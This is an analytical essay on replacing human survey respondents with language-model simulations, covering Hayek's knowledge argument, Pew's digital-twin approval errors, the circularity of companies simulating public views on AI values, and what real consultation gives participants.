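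*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) divides Hayek's argument into a diagnosis and an institutional claim. The diagnosis is that socially relevant knowledge is dispersed, depends on the situation and often changes too quickly for a central body to use it well. The institutional claim is that decisions should therefore be decentralised. Someone could accept the diagnosis and still want a minister to decide where to put a maternity clinic. Hayek left some room for this when he wrote that others can use a person's special knowledge only if they leave the decision to that person or make it "with his active coöperation". Consulting residents before moving a clinic is a form of cooperation.

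### From planning boards to simulated publics

Several authors have asked whether AI weakens Hayek's argument. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, suggests that AI may have fundamentally changed the debate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most detailed case in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They model a business such as a café chain, where each manager knows the neighbourhood's tastes. If only the managers can hold this knowledge, the business does better when they own their cafés. If AI can record it and pass it to headquarters, central control becomes more efficient, provided that the gains from coordination are large enough. *Context Engineering*, an essay responding to their work, argues that Hayek's problem remains even with AI.

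These authors discuss companies and economies, not opinion polls. Applying Hayek to simulated respondents is an inference from his argument, and it runs as follows:

1. Some of what an official needs to learn from the public is neither in the model's training text nor in the prompt.
2. Simulated answers depend only on the model, the prompt and random numbers.
3. Simulated answers therefore can't tell the official those things.

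The second statement is true of every simulation that gets no new human answers, but whether the first is true depends on what the official wants to know. The model may lack knowledge of events after its knowledge cutoff, local facts that nobody wrote down, skills that people can't put into words, or preferences that people form only when they face a choice.

### Why more simulated respondents add no information

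Let $\theta$ be the share of the public that approves of the president today. Let $M$ be the trained model, $Q$ all the prompts, including the backstories, and $S$ the simulated answers. Once the operator has fixed $M$ and $Q$, the program draws $S$ with random numbers that have nothing to do with $\theta$. Any particular set of answers is therefore equally likely whatever the public thinks:

$$p(S\mid M,Q,\theta)=p(S\mid M,Q).$$

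Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

$$p(\theta\mid M,Q,S)=p(\theta\mid M,Q).$$

Someone who already knew everything $M$ and $Q$ reveal about the public would learn nothing more about it from the simulated answers, no matter how many the program drew.

Two countries could have identical histories up to a model's knowledge cutoff, after which a scandal halves the president's support in one of them. An operator using the same model and prompts for both would get the same results, apart from chance differences. Even a million simulated respondents couldn't show which country had the scandal, but asking ten real people from each would at least give a hint.

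Running the simulation still has a purpose, because nobody can read the model's estimate directly from its billions of parameters. The draws reveal that estimate, but after a while further draws only repeat it. If the model's estimate is $p_M$ and the operator draws $m$ independent answers, the expected squared error is

$$(p_M-\theta)^2+\frac{p_M(1-p_M)}{m}.$$

The first part is the model's own error, and the second is chance, which is the only part that shrinks as $m$ grows.

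In April 2026, Pew's 4,981 digital twins put Donald Trump's approval at 46%, 12 points above the real figure of 34%. The usual formula gives the simulated result a standard error of 0.7 points, so a careless operator could have published it with a margin of error of 1.4 points. That is close to the 1.6 points Pew Research Center (2025) gave for a survey of 5,023 real adults. But this margin covers only chance error, and even with just 18 independent simulated answers, chance would typically have contributed less to the error than the model did. On this question, a perfectly random sample of 16 real people would have been about as accurate, on average, as the whole simulation.

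A former Google researcher claims in slides hosted by Sawtooth Software, a survey software company, that synthetic data "cannot be evaluated using statistical inference". This is right about the margin of error but too broad as a general claim, because statisticians can estimate and correct a model's error if they also have a human sample.

### Models as summaries of what people wrote

The proof doesn't show that simulated answers are worthless, because $M$ may already contain much information about the public. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to markets, bureaucracies and elections. A price summarises many facts about supply and demand, an election summarises millions of opinions, and a model summarises a vast amount of human writing. These summaries are all "lossy", meaning they leave out detail that nobody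 can recover from them. On this view, a simulated respondent is a crude way of consulting the people who wrote the training text.

Hayek's essay supports this reply more than his followers might expect. He thought the same problem arose with language and culture, and that people constantly use symbols and rules they don't understand, which lets them benefit from knowledge that none of them has individually. A language model could be another tool of this kind.

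The reply defeats the crude objection that a simulated public contains only its makers' assumptions, and it helps explain why models predict party voting fairly well. But a model doesn't take in new information the way a price does. When tin becomes scarce, the people who notice change what they buy, which moves the price. When a labour ward closes, the patients' anger has no effect on a model whose training has finished. Farrell and Shalizi point out in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that developers update the leading models only at long intervals because training them costs so much.

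The model also summarizes what people have written, which may differ from what they would say if asked. *Synthetic respondents*, an online review of studies, includes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models answered questions before the US Supreme Court. Their answers matched their training data better than they matched the answers of real survey respondents. Most people probably never write about the court's cases, so the training text would mainly reflect the views of those who do.

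Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large academic survey of American voters. They found weak results for subgroups, severe sensitivity to prompt wording, and reasons to doubt how the models reached their answers. It matters which of the three possibilities in the title is correct, because a model that has memorised an old survey result will look accurate only until opinion changes, while one that can infer how people react to events might follow the change.

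According to Farrell and colleagues, models tend to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. A model may therefore be a good guide to what Americans usually think of a president from the other party but a poor guide to what one town thinks of a closure announced last week.

### Events after the cutoff

Pew Research Center has measured Trump's approval repeatedly since the start of his second term, and its digital twins answered the same question in January and April 2026. Republicans and Democrats in the table include people who lean towards each party.

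| Approve of Trump | Early 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, real | 47% | 37% | 34% |
| All adults, simulated | – | 46% | 46% |
| Republicans, real | 84% | 72% | 69% |
| Republicans, simulated | – | 88% | 88% |
| Democrats, real | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Democrats, simulated | – | 7% | 8% |

Outdated training text can't fully explain the model's error, even though the simulated total was almost the same as the real one from early 2025. Among Republicans, the simulated figure was 88%, higher than in any of Pew's seven real surveys, so the model wasn't just repeating an old poll but also overestimated Republicans' loyalty. The training text may also have covered part of the decline, since overall approval had already fallen to 40% by April 2025.

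Pew also asked about events that the model had little or no chance to learn about in training. The conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026. The previous winter, immigration raids had started a public argument about whether officers should be allowed to hide their faces.

| | All adults, real | All adults, simulated | Republicans, real | Republicans, simulated |
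|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 36% | 48% | 67% | 93% |
| Think the US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 41% | 51% | 65% | 94% |
| Think the conflict will make Iranians worse off | 36% | 55% | 17% | 13% |
| Find it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38% | 17% | 67% | 35% |
| Find it acceptable for people to film immigration officers | 74% | 86% | 60% | 72% |

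The simulation showed nearly all Republicans approving of the strikes, when a third of real Republicans did not. It got Democrats' approval exactly right, at 9%, but 94% of simulated Democrats thought the conflict would make Iranians worse off, compared with 56% of real ones. Exaggerated partisanship seems a better description of these errors than Pew's, which is that they overstate support for the war. Pew's description fits most of the questions, but not the one about Iranians' future, on which the simulated public was more pessimistic than the real one.

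On face coverings, though, the simulation understated the gap between the parties. Real Republicans and Democrats were 56 points apart and the simulated ones only 34, mainly because the model greatly underestimated Republican support for the officers. An operator who had noticed the errors on Iran and reduced the party differences everywhere would have made this result worse.

Missing news can't explain all of the simulation's failures. Pew says it failed "especially – but not always" when circumstances had developed after the cutoff. On a question about data centres, 94% of simulated respondents chose the middle option, "a little", while only about half of real people did, with the rest choosing "a lot" or "nothing at all". This looks like the familiar problem of simulated respondents agreeing with each other too much.

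The three surveys provide stronger evidence in their trend questions, more than 120 of which Pew had asked before. The average error on these was 12 points, the same as for the surveys as a whole, and it did not depend on how much opinion had changed over the years. If missing news were the main source of error, the simulation should have done better on questions where opinion had barely moved. Hayek's point about change can explain why simulated approval didn't fall between January and April, but only part of why it was too high in the first place.

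*Using AI for Political Polling* (2024), on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, predicted that AI would extrapolate to new circumstances and policy issues "on par with human experts". Pew's results count against substituting such extrapolations for a poll. They don't quite refute the prediction, because Pew compared the model with the public, not with experts guessing what the public thought, and experienced pollsters might also have guessed badly on Iran.

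### Adding the news to the prompt

An operator can tell the model that a war has started. Retraining a leading model is slow, but *AI as Social Technology* notes that its prompts can change quickly. Adding the news replaces $Q$ with a new set of prompts that may contain more information about $\theta$. The proof still applies to the new prompts, but the simulation starts from better information. This refutes the claim that a model can't respond to anything after its cutoff.

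The best evidence that a model can predict people's reactions to a text is GPT-4's success in predicting the results of the survey experiments that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected. GPT-4's prompt included the text that participants had read. The same method might predict how people would react to a speech or a new policy.

However, everyone in those experiments received the text the researchers assigned. After a real air strike, some people read long reports, some see a short clip and many hear almost nothing. The operator has to guess who noticed what, and whom they discussed it with. Jonaitis and colleagues showed news to some of their simulated voters and still greatly overestimated the Democrats' lead in the polls.

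News reports can contain poll results. If the prompt includes an article saying that 37% of Americans approve of the president, a simulation may well produce a figure close to 37%, but the model would only be repeating what people had told a pollster. *Synthetic respondents* describes a study by Karanjai and colleagues (2025) in which letting a model look up relevant material improved its simulated answers, although the results may have reflected memorised data. To test fairly whether a model can predict reactions or only repeat them, researchers could give it reports of a new event with all the polling removed, then compare its answers with a survey taken afterwards.

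### Local facts that nobody wrote down

Suppose the minister simulates residents of the town whose labour ward has closed and asks what worries them. Some may well mention transport, because people have written about it when discussing many other hospital closures. Their answers might prompt an official to check the timetable and discover the problem with the first bus.

But the simulated residents of a town with an excellent bus service would probably mention transport too, because their answers reflect the problems towns usually have rather than those of a particular town. Simulation can suggest what to ask, but the minister still has to get the answer from a resident or a record.

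Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that records now capture more and more local knowledge. Hayek's shopkeeper may have known the customers better than a distant executive did, but Walmart's headquarters can now analyse detailed sales data from every store. A program with access to bus timetables and clinic appointments could also find the mismatch without asking anyone. Hayek's obstacle is now much smaller for facts that are recorded in this way.

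Walmart's system works because customers give it new information whenever they buy something, which a language model answering from old text doesn't get. The example is a good argument for connecting the ministry's computers to the bus company's, but it gives no reason to trust a poll of simulated residents.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that AI systems do badly in the "long tail", the vast number of rare situations with little data. They expect this weakness to shrink as systems accumulate data and learn to generalise from fewer examples. Generalising better would help a model guess more accurately about small towns with late buses, but the minister still couldn't learn from it that this particular bus was late unless the data contained some evidence of that.

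### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Discussions of Hayek often include tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to fully explain. *Context Engineering* gives the example of a factory foreman who knows which machine is about to fail. Hayek didn't use the term in his 1945 essay, but he pointed out how much people have to learn on the job after their formal training.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models can have tacit knowledge. Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that they can, using the philosopher Martin Davies's definition. It requires, roughly, that the system has structured internal states with describable meanings, and that one such state can account for a whole family of related answers. Davies thought neural networks couldn't meet these conditions, but Budding argues that some architectural features of current models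 do.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) contrasts this with an argument by Collins and Thorne (2026) about how scientists decide which papers to take seriously. Collins and Thorne say these judgements depend on knowledge that small groups of experts form by talking to each other, and that language models can't currently access this knowledge.

Both arguments could be correct, because they concern different knowledge. Speakers of English follow rules they can't state, but those rules shape every sentence they write, so a model can learn them. A remark that a specialist makes only in conversation with three colleagues leaves no written record for a model to learn from. Whether a model can learn something seems to depend more on whether it shows up in the data than on whether the people who know it can explain it.

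Tacit knowledge is a weak reason to prefer a real questionnaire to a simulated one. A foreman can't convey his feel for when a machine is failing by ticking a box, so a survey of real foremen would miss it too. The example instead supports giving him a part in deciding when to replace the machine, as Hayek recommended.

### Preferences that people form when they have to choose

Hayek wrote that only individuals know how important their ends are to them, and Acemoglu counts preferences and priorities among the dispersed information that Hayek had in mind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also treat preferences as knowledge that machines may never learn perfectly. They note that predictions work less well for people with unusual tastes.

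Some preferences may not exist before a person has to choose. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, from the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem, stresses that market outcomes emerge from people making choices and acting on them. Public opinion plausibly forms in a similar way, though this is an inference from the argument about markets. For example, a resident who has never thought about planning rules has no opinion about them for a poll to record or a model to predict.

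In one test, Verasight included a question of this kind, about whether people would prefer to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built or to leave the rules unchanged. The simulation put the wrong answer in the lead, exaggerated support for both sides and produced almost no "don't know" responses. A council relying on it would have expected two settled camps, whereas real "don't know" responses suggest that some residents might still be open to persuasion.

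A model might still be able to predict opinions that people haven't formed yet. A good backstory may already contain the values and circumstances that will decide how someone answers a new question. In Tessler and colleagues' virtual citizens' assembly, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose, and a good enough model might have predicted the rise from the participants' initial opinions. But checking that prediction would have required real people to deliberate. This part of the objection is therefore a reason to test such forecasts on people, but it doesn't show that accurate forecasts are impossible.

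### Whether the argument also counts against polls

Hayek's essay doesn't discuss polls, but anyone who uses it against simulated respondents should admit that it also limits what real ones can contribute. A factory owner who buys tin at a high price gives up money they could have spent on something else, whereas a poll respondent who asks for higher public spending and lower taxes gives up nothing. Polls also lump together people whose circumstances differ, which was Hayek's complaint about statistics. *AI as Social Technology* lists opinion surveys, prices and language models among the simplifications that make large societies manageable by discarding information.

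Survey answers can be informative even when they have no consequences for the respondent. Most people have no reason to lie to a pollster about whether they approve of the president. Real respondents' answers showed approval falling from 37% to 34%, a larger drop than chance alone would usually produce in samples of that size. The simulated figure stayed at 46% because it did not draw on answers from the people who had changed their minds.

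People give nothing up by answering a poll, and this matters more when they gain by exaggerating. Residents who want a bus route might all promise to use it every day. A council would learn more by running the bus for a month and counting the passengers than by polling either the residents or a model. This test is presumably consistent with Hayek's view, because the passengers would be acting on what they know.

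Real polls also have an advantage when nobody expects opinion to have changed. *AI as Social Technology* warns that a model may give no signal that it is dealing with a small group or a new situation. Pew's simulated approval figure looked as precise in April as in January, with no indication that more Republicans had turned against the president. An operator can guess that a war has made the model's estimate out of date and survey people. But the operator may never hear about a new bus timetable or a change in a clinic's hours except by continuing to survey people when there seems to be no need.

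## Asking simulated people what values AI should have

A company that trains a language model has to decide how the model should behave, such as whether it should give opinions on politics. The company could use a model it has already trained to simulate the public's views on this, but the company's earlier decisions about how to train that model would affect the answers.

### What companies have asked real people

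Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language. The model picks whichever of two responses fits a principle better, and further training makes it more likely to give responses like the ones it picked. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help choose the principles.

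Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what happened. Participants used a version of Pol.is, and each had to vote on up to 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275. A program then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement $s$ by multiplying together the shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

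$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller would have scored 0.57 and been excluded, despite about 83% support overall.

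*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because either group could block a statement. But a minority too small to form its own group had no way to block one.

About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people who talked to them noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained on the public's list relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test for social bias. The researchers did not directly measure whether it followed the principles, and *C3AI* (2025) describes this question as not yet investigated.

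OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible responses to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

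The 80% is weaker evidence of public approval than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the Spec itself.

Researchers and reasoning models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI reviewed these internally, considering risks participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation, and then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals reflected what they meant.

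Anthropic and OpenAI have both continued to ask people about AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic study reveals what users expect from AI and what worries them* describes interviews with 81,000 people in 159 countries. The most common worry was unreliability, at 26.7%. People gave all the answers, but a version of Claude conducted the interviews and Claude-based systems categorised the replies, so Anthropic's model still influenced the results. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), invited comments on them.

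### How a developer's choices can come back as answers

A company could replace the people in these exercises with respondents simulated by its own model. Feedback training would already have taught the model which answers the company prefers, so the simulated respondents would tend to approve of those preferences. The company could then cite their approval when it trained the next model.

The two models that Huang and colleagues trained provide some evidence for this. When shown principles that appeared only in the public's constitution, the model trained on that constitution tended to agree and the other tended to disagree. For example, one principle discouraged giving information without high confidence that it was valid. The first model agreed that accuracy should be a high priority, while the second replied that it did not make value judgements or have principles in that sense. Their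 training was otherwise identical, so the constitution probably caused the difference.

This evidence comes from a few prompts that the researchers wrote to bring out differences, and neither model was playing a member of the public. Giving the models a backstory might weaken the effect.

Even a partial effect could make a small error much larger over several rounds of training. Suppose a company sets its model's caution about medical questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The current setting is $v_t$ and the public's real average preference is $\theta$. The simulated public's answer is a mixture of the two, with a weight of $a$ on the current setting, plus a constant error $b$ from other sources. If the company adopts whatever answer it gets, the next setting is

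$$v_{t+1}=a\,v_t+(1-a)\,\theta+b.$$

With $a$ below 1 and no constant error, the setting would gradually approach what the public wants. With an error, it settles at

$$\theta+\frac{b}{1-a}.$$

If the public wants 40, $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 4, the setting ends up at 60. The 4-point error has grown to 20 points, and the simulated public's answers now match the company's policy exactly. These numbers are invented, and the real weight on a company's earlier choices may be much lower. But when answers from a company's own model match its policy, the model's training may have caused the match.

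### Whose opinions the models express

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured the effect of training on opinions more systematically. They put 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and compared the probabilities the models gave each answer with the percentages in the polls. If a question has $N$ ordered options, the score is

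$$1-\frac{W}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move for the two distributions to match. If everyone answered "a great deal" and a model always chose "a fair amount", the next of four options, $W$ would be 1 and the score 0.67.

Each of the 60 demographic groups studied, including Democrats and people over 65, was closer to overall American opinion than any of the models was. The table compares an OpenAI model trained only to predict text with a later one that was also trained on feedback.

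| Similarity to the opinions of | davinci (no feedback training) | text-davinci-003 (feedback training) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| People with incomes under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| People with incomes of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model was less like every group in the table than the earlier one was, though the drop was smallest for liberals. The common summary, that feedback training made the models more liberal, is therefore misleading. One reason for the drop is that the later model typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, and no group is that united. The two models may also have differed in ways other than feedback training.

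OpenAI's feedback-trained models most closely matched groups that resembled the workers the company had reported hiring to rate responses, although Santurkar and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't establish a link. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the models without such training, so the effect of feedback training seems to depend on how the developer does it. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly, and the model still matched some groups better than others.

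These models are several years old, but more recent work points to a related problem. Lyman and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the original GPT-3 studies, found that training models to behave acceptably suppresses minority opinions. A company that wants to know who would object to its policy needs to hear those opinions.

Training a model on rules the public chose doesn't make it a better substitute for the public. On the same questions from Pew, the model that Huang and colleagues trained on the public's constitution matched Americans across the political spectrum less closely than the model trained on Anthropic's, by 2 to 3 percentage points. They think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People with strong political views may well want a chatbot to stay out of politics, and a model that did so would be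 bad at imitating them.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) similarly compared one Anthropic model's answers to 2,556 survey questions with those of people in different countries. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

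Naming a country in the prompt made the model's answers more similar overall to those of people in that country, but some answers reflected stereotypes. When the model was asked to answer as someone from Russia would, it gave a 74% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. Only about 31% of Russians said so, the same share as in the United States. Asking the questions in Russian didn't bring the answers closer to Russian opinion than to American opinion.

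Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of feedback training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. This complicates the circularity argument, at least for differences between countries. Most of the model's original training text was in English, which probably explains much of its Western lean. But the developer chose that text too, so the developer's influence on a simulated public doesn't come only from feedback training.

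### Ways to reduce the circularity

A company could simulate the public with a base model, one that has had no feedback training. In the 2023 tests, base models generally matched American opinion better than feedback-trained models did, and nobody had trained them to prefer the company's answers. They were still skewed, matching moderates and people on lower incomes best. The training data for a base model built today may also include the companies' published principles, such as Anthropic's 79-page constitution of January 2026, and much commentary on them.

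If a company used other developers' models, the simulated answers would at least not directly repeat its own choices. If several models gave different answers, the company would also know that the result depended on the model. In Pew's tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 often disagreed widely. Agreement would be less informative, because models can share faults. All nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested poorly represented people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

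The most reliable remedy is to ask a random sample of real people the same question and use prediction-powered inference to correct the simulation. This would also remove the average error caused by the company's own training. In the medical caution example, it would bring the estimate back to about 40, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

How many interviews this saved would depend on how well a model can predict people's judgements of AI behaviour. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It used criteria for a good response that participants in OpenAI's 2025 study had rated or written themselves. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was to cite evidence from real trials. The researchers used the criteria to score new responses to 140 prompts, and 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part in the original study, then ranked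 the responses.

When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores agreed with the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. As with simulated polls, the group's view was easier to predict than an individual's. But these predictions relied on criteria from people who had considered the same prompts, so the test isn't direct evidence about simulated raters given only a backstory, which would have less information to use.

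Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each prompt, usually of four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. The shorter list agreed with the crowd's ranking about as well as the full list did (76% and 75%), but they acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. A company that looked only at agreement with the crowd would have little reason to keep the criteria that mattered to a minority.

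### Finding questions and settling them

Simulation is much safer for working out what to ask people than for deciding what they want. OpenAI used it for the first purpose in 2025. A model generated different points of view on the ideal response to each prompt and drafted responses to suit them, and people then ranked the responses. If the model invented a view that nobody held, it did little harm, because participants could rank that response last.

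A view that the model did not generate is a bigger problem. Participants could write their own criteria, but according to Hitzig and colleagues nobody else saw or rated them, so a good new idea could not win support. Pol.is handles this better because participants vote on each other's statements, but it still needs examples to start from. Huang and colleagues found that in pilots without examples, people were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope of the exercise. A model could help write a wider range of examples than the 21 the researchers used.

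Simulated respondents could also help a company choose among thousands of possible questions by showing where opinions might conflict. But the company shouldn't drop a question just because the simulated respondents all agree. The model that gave a strong economy a 1.35% chance would have suggested that people agreed about democracy, when they were deeply divided. Asking people some randomly chosen questions as well, whatever the simulation predicted, would reveal some of these mistakes.

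Researchers can also exclude questions that later become important. In 2023 Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. An AI agent with access to email could now do so, and a company might badly want the public's view on whether it should.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes leaving the final choice to people. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three model constitutions. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train a model on one of them. AI developers, research organisations and members of the public could all submit drafts, though a draft from the public would need 100,000 signatures to be considered. Nothing in the proposal would prevent any of these groups from using simulated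 respondents to improve their drafts. Because the council wouldn't write the constitutions itself, developers could have considerable influence over the options.

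## What people lose when they are not asked

If a future model could predict exactly how every resident of a town would answer any question, the council could learn what residents think without asking them. Critics of simulation argue that the residents would still lose something, because taking part does more than supply information.

### Predicted consent and real consent

A surgeon who knows for certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because she needs the patient's permission, and correctly predicting the answer doesn't give her that. Similarly, even if someone could forecast an election perfectly, the winner would take office because people voted, and voters can change their minds until they cast their ballots.

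In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable whatever decisions they lead to. They would keep language models away from formal democratic decisions, where people need fair and open procedures to settle conflicts of interest. They are more hopeful about using models in informal public debate.

This argument is strong when a decision needs someone's agreement or a vote is binding. It is much weaker against simulated polls. People who answer an ordinary poll about a congestion charge don't authorise the charge, and most residents never get the chance to answer, so a council that replaced the poll with an accurate simulation would not lose any consent it had before.

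Doctors sometimes act on predicted consent because they can't ask, as when they treat an unconscious patient the way they believe the patient would want. A council usually can ask its residents, and saving money is a weaker excuse for not asking than being unable to.

Digital twins raise a more direct problem of consent, because operators build them from real people's answers. AAPOR's code says that participants may refuse any question or withdraw from a study. A twin will answer a question about abortion even if the person it copies would have refused. *IA's Code In Action*, guidance from the Insights Association, an American trade body for market research, says that most participants probably don't know enough about synthetic participants to give informed consent. It recommends at least telling them that researchers may use their data in further studies. That seems too little, because people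 could agree to "further studies" without imagining that a copy of them would answer new questions.

### Objecting to the question and holding officials to account

Suppose the health minister asks a town's residents which of two sites they prefer for a new maternity clinic, and some reply that she should reopen the old labour ward instead. An accurate model could predict this objection if its operator let simulated respondents write freely. But real residents can also check whether the minister answered them, complain to a newspaper or campaign against her. They also learn from the consultation that a decision is coming, whereas an official can run a simulation without anyone in the town knowing.

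Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make a similar point about people who take part in research and AI development. Participants can withhold their data, opt out, express discontent, or report unethical conduct to a regulator or the press. Researchers who replace participants with models take over some of these powers, and other powers disappear.

Real participants also make it harder to misreport the results. If 200 residents opposed a closure and the minister announced that the town supported it, any of them could contradict her. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, warn of "results shopping", in which a party faction commissions simulations until it gets the answer it wants. Parties already select and leak findings from human focus groups for internal arguments, but a human group can take weeks to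 organise, while a simulation can take only hours.

A council could answer part of this objection by publishing its model, prompts and results before it decided. Outsiders could then rerun the simulation, which they can't do with a focus group, and residents would be warned of the decision. But residents would also need a way to reply, and if the council gave them one, it would be holding a consultation.

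### Publics that form by working on a problem

Even an accurate prediction of what people want might not help them accept a decision. In *AI and Democratic Publics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that people form most of their political views and interests in groups. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they describe a public as people who share a problem, recognise it and act together to solve it. Members' views shape what the group wants, and working in the group changes those views.

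One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to transplant patients in the United States, whose history David Robinson tells in *Voices in the Code*. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donor families who had different ideas of fairness. They took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. Even if a perfect model had predicted the final formula on the first day, patients who did badly under it would have received it from strangers, without having argued for something better or heard why others disagreed.

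Another example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which angered the coalition's progressive Christians but pleased many of its Muslim and rural members. Their leaders had been meeting regularly for years, and after difficult discussions the coalition stayed together. The next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority. An accurate poll of its members in 2022, real or simulated, would have shown a deep split, and its readers might have concluded that the coalition was finished.

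Both examples are successes, and Farrell and Han say that ISAIAH is not typical of such groups. They also point out that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis to rise, so organising together doesn't always strengthen democracy. Farrell and Han don't offer much support for the usual forms of public input either. They doubt that randomly selected assemblies can replace parties and movements, because the members meet briefly and then disperse. People who fill in questionnaires on their own form even fewer ties.

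Replacing a poll with an accurate simulation would therefore do little harm of this kind. The greater danger is that officials might stop meeting the tenants' association or the patients' group because they could already predict the members' views with a model.

### Who gets to describe a group

People who run simulations also decide how to describe the people they simulate. Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 articles, reports and commercial products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with models. They judged ten to be in favour, five mixed and one critical. Eight of the 16 suggested that simulation could make data more diverse, for example by adding women, racial minorities or "vulnerable populations".

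Agnew and colleagues object that if models replaced participants, groups whom researchers have long excluded or exploited would appear in the data without gaining any influence over the research. They consider this problem intrinsic to substitution, so better models would not solve it. They seem right about influence. A better model might describe Somali mothers in a town more accurately, but the operator would still choose the label "Somali mothers", write the backstories and decide which answers mattered.

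Ordinary survey researchers do much of this as well. They write the categories, and a respondent who ticks a box for ethnicity has no say in the report. The objection therefore also applies to research in which people only answer questions. Agnew and colleagues criticise such shallow participation too.

They also argue that researchers interpret people's answers by imagining themselves in the same position, and have little basis for doing this with a model. In their example, an alien wanders into a laboratory and presses the button for "two" on a seven-point preference scale, and the researcher can't conclude that the alien prefers anything. This matters less if the simulation is accurate and the operator wants only a percentage, because the operator doesn't need to interpret each answer. The problem is more serious when the operator asks why people hold a view, since a model could predict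 their answers correctly and still give a reason that nobody has.

Agnew and colleagues suggest letting participants help to set the agenda, then supervise the models that stand in for them and challenge the output. They add that some groups may not want to take part, and that researchers should ask them whether they do. Simulation could be welcome where questions are painful. A hospital might test drafts of a questionnaire about stillbirth on a model so that bereaved parents see only the best version. If a parents' organisation agreed to this and real parents answered the final questionnaire, the parents would keep their influence and suffer less distress.

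### When the alternative is asking nobody

Officials make many decisions without consulting anyone, so a simulation may take nothing from residents. The consultations they do hold miss most people. If 300 people in a town of 60,000 reply, the council has heard from 0.5% of residents. Even a rough simulation might remind an official to consider night-shift workers or private tenants.

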